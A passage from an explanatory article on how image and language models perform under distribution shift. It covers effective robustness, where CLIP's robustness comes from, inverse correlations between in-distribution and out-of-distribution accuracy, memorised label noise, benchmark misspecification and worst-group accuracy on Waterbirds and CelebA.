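C has the smallest gap and the highest OOD accuracy, and the latter makes it the best of the three to deploy. Its effective robustness is still zero, because any standard model with 95% accuracy on ImageNet would do as well on the OOD data. Random guessing has no gap, so a small gap alone isn't a good reason to choose a model either.

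A model's effective robustness can rise while its accuracy falls on both the ordinary and the shifted test. Taori and colleagues tested networks that had been hardened against tiny, deliberately misleading changes to pixels. On a video test that scores a network on the worst of several neighbouring frames, these networks were on average 6.7 points above the line. But hardening a ResNet-50, a common image network, lowered its accuracy on those worst frames by 8.5 points on average. Hardening also lowered its ordinary accuracy, so the line predicted a lower score on the video test.

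### What moved models off the line in 2020

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. The models included 78 standard models, 86 with special treatment to improve robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual ImageNet training set. Many of the test conditions were synthetic, made by adding noise, blur or artificial weather to existing images. Others were natural, with unaltered photographs from a different source, such as ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles.

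Robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, and most of the special treatments made models no more robust to natural shifts than their ordinary accuracy predicted. So a network's good performance on computer-generated fog is only weak evidence that it will handle natural shifts in real photographs.

The main exception was training on larger and more diverse data. Among the most accurate models, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. These gains are small, and size alone did not guarantee them. Two networks trained on the same 300 million images from Google's private JFT collection were 1.1 points above the line and 0.23 points below it.

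ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while the scores of stronger models rise steeply with ordinary accuracy, so a baseline made of two straight pieces fits better than a single line. Against a single line, the strongest ordinary models would have appeared robust merely because of how the photographs were selected.

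### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining is the usual way to expose a network to broader data. A developer trains the network on a large general dataset, then fine-tunes it by training it further on data for the task. The developer can also skip fine-tuning and use the network "zero-shot".

Miller and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for other tasks. The fine-tuned networks had higher ID and OOD accuracy than networks trained from scratch. On a remake of CIFAR-10 and on the satellite images, both groups fell on the same line, so pretraining raised OOD accuracy only as much as the gain in ID accuracy predicted. The pretrained networks followed a different line only on the wildlife-camera images.

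Miller and colleagues suggest that camera angles may explain the difference. ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, which could help a network classify photos from a wildlife camera in a new position. That variety would help little with satellite images, which are all taken from overhead. This explanation fits their Gaussian model, which produces a line only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. Pretraining data may contain information about the shift, and a model that has used this information can lie above the line.

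Zero-shot use had a clearer effect. Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10 pictures, allowing only answers that matched the ten classes. Training should not have given these networks an advantage on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures over the remade ones, since it included neither dataset. Their results fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on the two sets but still below it. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from learning the peculiarities of the CIFAR-10 training data, and part from the new pictures being harder for current networks.

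To see what happens between these two extremes, Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured both accuracies after every pass through the data. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then shrank. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, although some remained on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, paintings and other renditions. Networks trained from random initial weights never had a significant amount.

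A model can lose effective robustness while its accuracy on shifted data improves. Suppose model B in the example continues training until it scores 85% on ImageNet and 75.2% on the new photographs. Its OOD accuracy has risen by more than 9 points, but the line predicts 75.2% for a model with its ImageNet accuracy, so its effective robustness has fallen from 3.2 points to zero. In the experiments, too, both accuracies kept rising while the advantage over the line disappeared.

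At its peak, the most accurate of these networks also made unusual errors. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images were misclassified by every standard model in the comparison, but this network got a tenth of them right. Those 237 images were spread over 198 classes, and the researchers saw no pattern in them. Mania and Sra had explained the line by arguing that stronger models tend to get right nearly everything that weaker ones do. The pretrained network departed from that tendency at its peak and returned to it by the end of fine-tuning.

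Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining datasets raised peak effective robustness, but nothing Andreassen and colleagues tried preserved it at high accuracy. One possible explanation was that the network was forgetting its pretraining, since fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 had cut one network's ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it had without them.

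Full fine-tuning may still be best for someone who only wants good results on unfamiliar images. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning methods across six kinds of image, such as photographs, infographics and quick drawings, without subtracting a baseline. Full fine-tuning had the highest average robustness score, 73%. Training only a final layer on top of the pretrained network had the lowest, 61%, and the other methods differed little.

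### Where CLIP's advantage came from

The largest apparent exception to the line was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. To classify a picture zero-shot, CLIP compares it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. Researchers later trained open versions on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images from the web. One of these scores 62.9% on ImageNet and 49.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. On the line for ImageNet models, even a model with 68% on ImageNet would score only about 14% on the sketches.

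An advantage of 35 points is far larger than any in the 2020 comparison. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its captions, its training method and the amount and type of data. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes the gain to which images the network learned from, after experiments ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the training method. The result leaves open whether varied images teach a network something general or whether the web simply contains a lot of sketches.

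Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP owes its robustness to training images that closely match the test images. For each test sketch, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION picture that resembled the sketch more closely than that. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the rest, its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. That was still about 30 points above the ImageNet line, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

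But deleting the pictures that most resemble a particular sketch of a dog leaves many other sketches, including those of cats. The researchers acknowledged this, and much the same group removed the whole style in a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that could sort the unlabelled images. At least 6.4% of the images in a "pruned" dataset from the earlier study turned out to be renditions.

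They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after cleaning the test sets in the same way:

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. Sorting the images also threw out many ambiguous ones, which could have made the photographs-only set poorer in other ways, but putting renditions back was enough to restore the accuracy (middle row). On most rendition tests, the photographs-only network did about 0.4 times as well as a network trained on a random sample of equal size, and this ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

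The two studies are compatible, but the later one is a better test of whether CLIP can handle a style it has never seen. Most of CLIP's skill with sketches came from training on sketches and similar pictures. A little skill did transfer from photographs to renditions, since networks trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

On natural photographs, such as those in ObjectNet, the CLIP model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as the versions trained on all of LAION. This could be real generalisation, or the 57 million web photographs it trained on could already include plenty of objects in unusual positions, such as chairs lying on their sides. We can't tell which from removing renditions alone.

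### The choice of baseline

Another objection to CLIP's advantage is that the line is based on ImageNet accuracy, which is in-distribution accuracy for a network trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, another collection of captioned images, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test. With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models and so looked more robust. When the researchers used accuracy on held-out YFCC images instead, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models.

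Each group looks robust when the "ordinary" test matches the other group's training data. A model scores relatively low on a test that doesn't match its own training data, so the line predicts a low OOD accuracy, which the model easily exceeds.

Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from two ordinary accuracies, x and y, one for each training source:

logit(β(x, y)) = a × logit(x) + b × logit(y) + c

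The constants a, b and c come from fitting a plane to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two sources. For CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images, most of the advantage disappears:

| OOD test | Average effective robustness, ImageNet accuracy only | Average effective robustness, both accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
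| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |

The plane also predicts much better, with R² for ImageNet-R rising from 0.216 to 0.982. The result holds less well for stronger LAION models that other researchers had trained. Their average advantage on ImageNet-R fell from 39.8 points to 7.5 but did not disappear.

This is a good reason not to credit CLIP with a special kind of robustness, though its accuracy on sketches is still real and useful. LAION contains many renditions, so a test set drawn from it presumably contains some too, and accuracy on that test set partly measures skill with drawings. A prediction based on that accuracy already takes this skill into account, so it leaves little of CLIP's accuracy on sketches unexplained. Shi and colleagues question whether the usual OOD tests are still OOD for models with such broad training data.

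Their results also suggest that fine-tuning may not have to remove the whole advantage. With both ordinary accuracies taken into account, LAION-trained CLIP models kept an average effective robustness of 4.7 points under WiSE-FT, a method that combines a network's weights from before and after fine-tuning, compared with 2.0 under plain fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion because it is unclear what counts as the combined network's training distribution.

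### Language models and the same problem

The choice of an ordinary test causes the same problem with text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that training text had far more influence than architecture, list losses (lower is better) for small language models trained on different collections. One Mamba model was trained on a version of The Pile, a mixed collection of text, and another of the same size was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

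| Test | Trained on The Pile | Trained on FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Text from The Pile | 2.75 | 4.02 |
| Text from FineWeb-Edu | 3.32 | 2.90 |
| Average over five text collections | 3.41 | 3.63 |
| Average over test questions | 4.70 | 3.88 |

The Pile model is better on average across five collections of general text, but worse on the test questions. Its average is good largely because it trained on one of the five collections. If the ordinary test had been FineWeb-Edu text, the models would have ranked the same as they did on the questions.

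So ordinary scores rank models most reliably when the models share training data. When their data differ, one model may score better only because the test more closely resembles its training set. The study does not entirely rule out other influences, and it mentions separate work in which gradually adding layers during training changed how language-model loss related to task accuracy.

### If "out of distribution" has no clear meaning

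Whether data are out of distribution depends on the training set as well as the test set. ImageNet-Sketch is out of distribution for a network trained almost entirely on photographs, but for a network trained on LAION, it's closer to an ordinary test on a less common type of image. Test sets are often partly out of distribution for networks trained on web-scale data.

A test image's similarity to the training data can be measured by degree, not just as a yes or no. In the 2023 study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues scored how closely each test sketch resembled its nearest match in the training data. CLIP was right on 35% of the sketches with no similar counterpart and on up to 69% of those with near-duplicates. A benchmark average mixes these cases, so a developer could raise it by collecting more near-duplicates without improving the network's accuracy on unfamiliar images.

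Removing a whole category of images before training gives a cleaner test, but researchers have to decide which images belong to the category. Difficult cases in the 2023 study include tattoos, which may or may not count as sketches, and photographs of objects with small drawings on them. The images in ImageNet-A mainly have in common that one network misclassified them, so there may be no category to remove. Outsiders can't carry out either check on a model whose developer keeps the training data private.

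Broad data can still make a network safer to use by making familiar some conditions that would otherwise have been unfamiliar. The renditions experiment suggests that this benefit depends heavily on what the collection contains, and that many pictures of other things are a poor substitute. A web-scale collection may well include people carrying mattresses, but a developer would have to search it or test the detector on such people to learn whether it includes enough of them, seen from the height of a car's camera.

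## When does the relation weaken or reverse?

Choosing a network by its in-distribution accuracy works only if its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy rises too, and on some datasets it doesn't. Miller and colleagues reported an early exception in Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection. The training images come from three hospitals and the OOD test images from another. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that the way a hospital stains its slides or collects its samples can create spurious correlations, which may lower a network's accuracy at the new hospital.

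Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, studied ten networks trained on these images. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets their starting values and the order of their training examples. Classifiers built on them in the standard way were right on roughly 94% to 98% of new images from the training hospitals, and on about 79% to 89% of a set of OOD images meant for tuning. The networks differed even more on the main OOD test, where random guessing would score 50%. The researchers plotted one network's results on that test on an axis from 45% to 70% and another's on an axis from 65% to 90%.

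### Equal scores from different clues

Underspecification occurs when models with equal ID accuracy differ widely in OOD accuracy because the training data give no basis for choosing between them.

Suppose a network can use the shape of the cells and the colour of the stain. At the training hospitals, either clue alone gives 95% accuracy, and the two go wrong independently. The network adds the evidence from shape to w times the evidence from the stain. At a new hospital, shape works as well as before, but only a fraction r of the stain's signal remains. If r is 0, the stain carries no information about tumours, and if r is −1, it points the wrong way. When the evidence from each clue follows a bell curve with the same spread, the accuracies are

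training hospitals: Φ(1.645 × (1 + w) / √(1 + w²))

new hospital: Φ(1.645 × (1 + rw) / √(1 + w²))

where 1.645 is the probit of 95%. Here are the results for five networks at three possible new hospitals:

| Weight on stain | Training hospitals | Half the signal remains (r = 0.5) | Stain uninformative (r = 0) | Stain reversed (r = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (shape only) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
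| 0.5 | 98.6% | 96.7% | 92.9% | 76.9% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 95.9% | 87.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 92.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |
| Stain only | 95.0% | 79.5% | 50.0% | 5.0% |

The networks with weights 0.5 and 2 both score 98.6% at the training hospitals, but where the stain is uninformative, one scores 92.9% and the other 76.9%. The shape-only and stain-only networks also tie at the training hospitals, but differ by 45 points where the stain is uninformative. Testing on more slides from the training hospitals would not distinguish the networks in either pair, so something as arbitrary as the random seed may determine which one a developer gets.

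The same thing happens with text. Teney and colleagues cite a study in which McCoy and colleagues repeatedly trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Versions trained with different random seeds scored similarly on the ordinary test but varied widely on HANS, another test of the same skill.

### Five patterns

A large study by Wenzel and colleagues (2022) found that the rising line is only one of several patterns. As Teney and colleagues describe it, Wenzel's group fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for many different tasks, varied the architecture and other choices, and plotted ID against OOD accuracy for each task. Four patterns came up, and Teney and colleagues add a fifth:

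| Pattern | Example | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Train on clip art, test on sketches | Mild shift, so ID gains bring OOD gains |
| Vertical line | Train on sketches, test on photographs | Underspecification, with all models at a similar high ID accuracy |
| Low horizontal line | Train on infographics, test on quick drawings | Shift so severe that no model does well |
| No clear trend | Train on one wildlife-camera location, test on another | Underspecification in a task that is also hard to learn |
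| Falling line (added by Teney and colleagues) | Camelyon17 | Higher ID accuracy comes at the cost of OOD accuracy |

Teney and colleagues attribute the falling line to misspecification. Training selects for accuracy on the training distribution, and the model that does best there isn't the one that does best elsewhere. In the invented example, training favours a stain weight of 1 because it gives 99.0% accuracy at the training hospitals. If the stain is uninformative at the new hospital, the best weight there is 0. Moving from shape only to equal weights raises ID accuracy by 4 points and lowers OOD accuracy by about 7.

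They also prove this for a simple linear model that predicts a number y. Some inputs have the same relation to y in both distributions. The others, the spurious inputs, are copies of y with random noise added, and the amount of noise differs between ID and OOD data. Using one more spurious input always reduces the ID error, but it increases the OOD error if the noise in that input changes enough. An increase in noise can cause this even if the input stays positively correlated with y.

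Teney and colleagues order the patterns by the size of the shift, from rising lines for mild shifts, through underspecification and then falling lines, to no transfer. They call this ordering informal, and size is probably not the best way to explain the patterns. Miller and colleagues found one of their tightest lines on satellite images taken years after the training images. In the invented hospital, only the stain changes, yet the ranking reverses if the networks rely on it. As in the Gaussian theorem, the pattern depends on whether the shift affects the features a network uses.

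### How Teney and colleagues found falling lines

Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift. This didn't match the experience of Teney and colleagues, who set out to find one.

For each of the ten Camelyon17 networks, the researchers froze the features, which are the numbers the network computes from an image, and retrained only the final linear classifier. They used ten new random seeds and one to ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 classifiers. The new seeds made little difference, but among classifiers trained for different numbers of passes, those with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy in nearly all ten networks. The effect was small. In close-up plots for the tuning images, each axis covers only about two percentage points.

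To cover a wider range, they also trained classifiers in groups of 24 and penalised those that relied on the same features. The quantity that training minimises is

L = L_classification + λ × Σ ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

where the sum runs over all training images and all pairs of classifiers i and j. Here h stands for the features of an image, and the gradient ∇g_i(h) records how strongly classifier i's output responds to a small change in each feature. If two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, the product of their gradients is large, and so is the penalty. Training therefore pushes the classifiers towards different clues. The researchers set λ to 10 because this setting, with 24 classifiers, gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

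This produced another 24,000 classifiers, which made the pattern much easier to see. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy rose further. The pattern was clearer for some of the ten networks than for others.

Teney and colleagues looked for the same pattern in five more datasets. They left out the diversity penalty and used standard training and common variations on it, such as showing the network equal numbers of examples from each class. They recorded ID and OOD accuracy after every pass through the training data.

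| Dataset | Task | OOD test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv | Assign a research abstract to one of 172 categories | Different time period | Clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds | Tell two kinds of bird apart | Backgrounds swapped, worst group | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments | Worst group | Minimal with linear classifiers, more pronounced with fine-tuning |
| Yearbook | Classify portraits as male or female | Different time period | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
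| MIMIC-Readmission | Predict whether a patient will soon return to hospital | Different time period | Mostly rising |

They count inverse correlations on four of the five datasets. That is fair if any trade-off counts, but the four differ greatly. Choosing among the Yearbook networks by ID accuracy would usually work well, with a small loss in OOD accuracy among the networks with the highest ID accuracy. Waterbirds is an artificial dataset whose makers deliberately reversed the link between bird and background. Of the five, the research abstracts are the best evidence that a natural shift can produce a clear trade-off, because nobody designed the change in what researchers wrote about.

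### Did earlier studies test too few kinds of model?

Teney and colleagues say that earlier studies missed inverse relations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance because they sampled too narrow a range of models. Most varied the architecture, but different architectures often learn similar things. Some trained every model for the same number of epochs, which hides any trade-off that develops during training. Plotting networks with different seeds together can also hide an inverse relation within each network, because the differences between networks are much larger.

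They tested the last two points on their own Camelyon17 data. They kept only the classifiers trained in the standard way for ten passes over the training data, and plotted all ten networks together. The falling trends disappeared, leaving the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

Throwing away models with low ID accuracy has a similar effect. *Spawrious* (2023), which introduced a benchmark for spurious correlations, reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy and noted that all the methods it tested scored 98% to 99% on the ID test. Teney and colleagues reply that its experiments could not have shown a positive or negative correlation because they covered too narrow a range of ID accuracy.

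The criticism is well supported for studies like these. It is weaker against Miller and colleagues, who varied the length of training on CIFAR-10. Varying training length was enough to reveal a trade-off on Camelyon17, but it revealed none on CIFAR-10. A diversity penalty might still have moved some networks off the line.

The reversal matters less in practice if nobody would use the models on the falling part of the curve. Many of the Camelyon17 classifiers exist only because the researchers penalised similarity, and a hospital would have no reason to train them. To find the few that do well at a new hospital, it would need labelled slides from that hospital. Teney and colleagues also acknowledge that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which build in extra knowledge about the task, beat all their classifiers on both ID and OOD accuracy. A buyer comparing all available models could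 therefore still find that the one with the highest ID accuracy also had the highest OOD accuracy.

Some of the reversed cases involve ordinary choices, though. Every developer has to decide when to stop training, and on Camelyon17 the stopping point with the best ID accuracy was usually not the one with the best OOD accuracy. For the standard Camelyon17 classifiers, choosing badly lowered OOD accuracy by about a point or two, far less than the difference a new random seed could make. The models for the research abstracts were also standard, though very small, with ID accuracies of only around 50%.

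Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often inverse correlations occur. Their more modest conclusion, that nobody can know in advance which pattern a new task will follow, is easier to defend. They recommend tracking accuracy on several distributions, and disagree with Wenzel and colleagues' advice to concentrate on in-distribution error.

More data of the same kind may not help either. If the training hospitals tend to stain tumour slides differently from other slides, a million more slides from those hospitals will have the same bias. In the invented example, training would still favour a weight of 1.

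### Memorised mistakes

Wrong labels can also produce a falling line. Most large datasets contain some mislabeled examples, and a big enough network can learn to reproduce every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), examines how fitting these wrong labels affects accuracy under shift.

If a photograph of a cyclist is mislabelled "pedestrian", the bicycle can't help a network reproduce that label, because bicycles indicate "cyclist" everywhere else. To memorise the label, the network has to use nuisance features, which are details unrelated to the task, such as a particular pattern of leaves. Relying on them a little may do no harm on ordinary images, where they vary at random and their effects mostly cancel out. But a shift that changes many of them at once in ways that favour a wrong answer can change the network's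 answer.

Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours. The task was to classify whether a digit was less than 5. They tied colour to the label for 35% of the images in one part of the training data and 70% in another, but for only 10% in the OOD test. They also flipped some of the training labels, and trained small networks of different widths until each reproduced all its training labels. Networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy when few labels were flipped, but lower OOD accuracy when many were.

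They repeated the test with about 400 models on FMoW, the satellite images that Miller and colleagues had used. The task had five kinds of object, and 90% of the training images followed an artificial pairing of objects with regions of the world. The OOD test used the original later images, without that pairing. The researchers added noise by corrupting training labels with a probability of 0.5, then fine-tuned several standard networks with different widths and training settings.

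Among networks that had fully learned correct labels, out-of-distribution error rose with in-distribution error, as usual, but among those that had fully memorised the noisy labels, it fell as in-distribution error rose. As a control, the researchers looked at networks trained on the same noisy labels that had not memorised them all, because training stopped early, the networks were narrower or the settings discouraged memorisation. In these networks the two errors again rose together, though the relation was weaker than with correct labels. When the researchers kept the noise but removed the pairing of objects with regions, there was almost no correlation.

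On the satellite images, the relation reversed only when wrong labels, full memorisation and a spurious correlation were combined. The result is therefore less alarming for developers who stop training early or check labels carefully, and few companies would knowingly train on data with nearly that many wrong labels. But the same images can give a rising or a falling line depending on how people prepare the training set, so a line found with one training set is weak evidence about another.

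#### The lower bound

Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on OOD error for a linear classifier. The classifier gives each feature a weight, and the shift changes only nuisance features. Let k be the number of nuisance features the classifier uses, and suppose that:

- the size of each of their weights is between τ and M,
- the shift pushes against those weights on average, with strength γ,
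- no example has a score above C, where a positive score means the classifier chooses the positive class, and C is at most kτγ.

If the shift in each feature is independent and has a spread of at most σ, then for any example with a positive score,

probability that the shift reverses the answer ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

On average, each nuisance feature pushes the score down by at least τγ, and an average push of at most C/k is needed to bring the score to zero. As k grows, the small pushes add up while their random variations partly cancel. With invented values of τ = M = 1, γ = 0.25, σ = 0.5 and C = 5, the shift reverses the answer with a probability of at least 34% for 30 nuisance features and at least 96% for 60.

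The researchers then simulated the effect of more data, using one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and training data with 20% of the labels wrong. As the training set grew, the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell, whereas both rose when all the labels were correct. More data can lower OOD accuracy because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. Stronger regularisation, which keeps weights small, improved both accuracies, but larger noisy datasets still led to lower OOD accuracy at every strength they tried.

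But the researchers designed the simulated shift to work against the classifier. After training it, they looked at the sign of each nuisance weight and moved that feature in the opposite direction. Few natural shifts would oppose a particular classifier so closely. When the researchers turned the shift away from that direction, the relation gradually changed from falling to rising as the angle approached 90 degrees. As in the Gaussian model, a random shift in many dimensions is almost always close to that angle, so it should do little to reverse the relation. The simulation is better evidence that the relation can reverse than that it usually does. The finding about larger datasets comes from this simulation, not from the experiments with images.

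### Benchmarks that can't reveal a shortcut

Shortcuts can hurt OOD accuracy, yet OOD accuracy often rises with in-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this to the benchmarks. They argue that many popular tests of robustness to spurious correlations don't change those correlations in a way that hurts a model that relies on them. A network that uses every available clue then does well on the OOD test, and removing its shortcuts brings no visible benefit.

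Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the images in one dataset showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A network could score well by detecting the tube. If the X-rays from a new hospital also show treated patients with tubes, it will score well there too. But it may fail on the patients who most need it to work, those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet.

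An OOD test therefore has to change the shortcut enough to expose it. In an earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen and co-authors describe two ways to do this. The OOD data can reverse the spurious correlation or make it much weaker compared with the noise.

At the invented hospital where half of the stain's signal remains, the network that uses both clues equally scores 95.9%, slightly more than the 95.0% of the network that uses only shape. A test there would give a developer no reason to remove the stain shortcut. When the stain is uninformative or reversed, the shape-only network scores much higher. According to the formula, the shape-only network outperforms the equal-weight network only when r is below √2 − 1, meaning that less than about 41% of the stain's signal remains.

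Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues prove that when a shift meets their conditions, there should be no strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy. They also audit datasets from two widely used benchmark collections, DomainBed and WILDS. Most show such a correlation, which suggests that these datasets are unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on shortcuts. *Spawrious* similarly points out that the OOD satellite images in WILDS don't reverse the spurious correlations in the training images.

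Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark "misspecified" when it doesn't penalise the shortcut it is supposed to detect. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for something close to the opposite, a training goal that makes OOD accuracy worse because it maximises ID accuracy. A dataset on which OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises is therefore misspecified in Teney and colleagues' sense, but may be a good benchmark by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues' definition.

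Checking for a rising line is only a rough way to judge a benchmark. The line is also missing when every model does badly on the test, and in that case its absence is little evidence about shortcuts. A rising line can also appear even when the shift penalises shortcuts. Suppose a researcher happened to train only networks that rely on the stain at least as much as on shape. At a hospital with an uninformative stain, their accuracy would rise from 50.0% to 87.8% as their ID accuracy rose from 95.0% to 99.0%, and the graph would not show that a shape-only network could reach 95.0% there. Something similar may have happened in the satellite experiment with correct labels, where the relation was positive even though the OOD test lacked the artificial pairing of objects with regions.

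Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used a method called OODSelect to look for groups of examples that break the overall trend. They traced some of the positive correlations between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance to the pooling of dissimilar examples.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest building better tests by looking for natural events that sharply change a correlation, such as a pandemic. According to Stanford HAI, they also advise against averaging results across datasets, because an average can hide large differences.

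Most shifts in deployment are arguably mild. Next year's images from the same satellite programme, or slides from another hospital with similar equipment, may preserve most correlations fairly well. Mania and Sra's explanation of the line also depends on shifts being mild. If mild shifts are the norm, a benchmark with a rising line represents ordinary use well, and a developer who removes a partly reliable clue could make the network worse. For example, the network that uses both clues is the better choice at the hospital where half of the stain's signal remains.

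That is a good defence of these benchmarks as a guide to average performance, but a network chosen for its average can occasionally do very badly. Suppose the stain keeps half its signal at 99 of 100 new hospitals and reverses at the other one. The network that uses both clues still beats the shape-only network by about half a point on average, but its accuracy at the hospital with the reversed stain is 50%.

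## Can a good average hide a failing subgroup?

A network can do well on average across a hospital's patients and still do badly on one group of them. If the group is small, its errors barely affect the average. The average may even improve while the group's results get worse.

### The average as a weighted sum

Divide the test data into m groups. If p_g is the share of examples in group g and e_g is the model's error rate on that group, then

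overall error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + p_m e_m

Suppose that 98% of the pedestrians in a test set are walking and 2% are using wheelchairs, and that a company is considering replacing detector A with detector B:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among people walking | 2% | 1% |
| Misses among wheelchair users | 20% | 40% |
| Overall misses, 98% walking and 2% in wheelchairs | 2.36% | 1.78% |
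| Overall misses, half and half | 11% | 20.5% |

A's overall error rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% = 2.36%, and B's is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 40% = 1.78%. B's average error is about a quarter lower than A's, but B misses wheelchair users twice as often. B has the lower average as long as fewer than 1 in 21 pedestrians (about 4.8%) use wheelchairs. Outside a clinic where half the pedestrians use them, B is much worse than A.

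Reporting each group's error separately would reveal the problem, but only if the test set is large enough. A test set of 1,000 pedestrians would include about 20 wheelchair users, of whom A would miss about four and B about eight. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, here 80% for A and 60% for B. Overall accuracy is an average of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy however those shares change. This guarantee is far more useful than the classical bound, but it holds only if the new data contain the same groups and the examples within each group are of the same kind as before.

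### How training picks up the background

Waterbirds, one of the datasets on which Teney and colleagues found a trade-off, is a standard test of worst-group accuracy. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting photographs of birds onto pictures of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. The test set puts half of each kind on each background, which gives enough examples to measure the rare groups, and the researchers weight the average accuracy to match the training proportions.

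Training reduces a network's average loss, and a rule that uses only the background is right on 95% of the training images. After one pass through the data, a network trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 93.8% but only 6.7% on its worst group. The background is probably not the only reason. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, so the network may also have favored the more common label.

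Once a network has learned the background rule, most of its remaining errors are on the exceptions. It can correct them by learning what waterbirds look like or by memorising 56 pictures. After 300 passes through the training data, the network labelled every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images from its worst group was only 60.0%. It had apparently learned something about how waterbirds look and memorised some of the pictures.

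The few training birds on mismatched backgrounds still help. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, a 2025 paper, compares the usual dataset with a version in which every training bird is on its matching background. Under standard training, worst-group accuracy was 64.9% with the mismatched birds and 46.4% without them. When every background matches, the bird and the background predict the training labels equally well, so a network can fit the labels using either one.

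Sagawa and colleagues ran the same comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task there is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. These are the results of three versions of standard training:

| Standard training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
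| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
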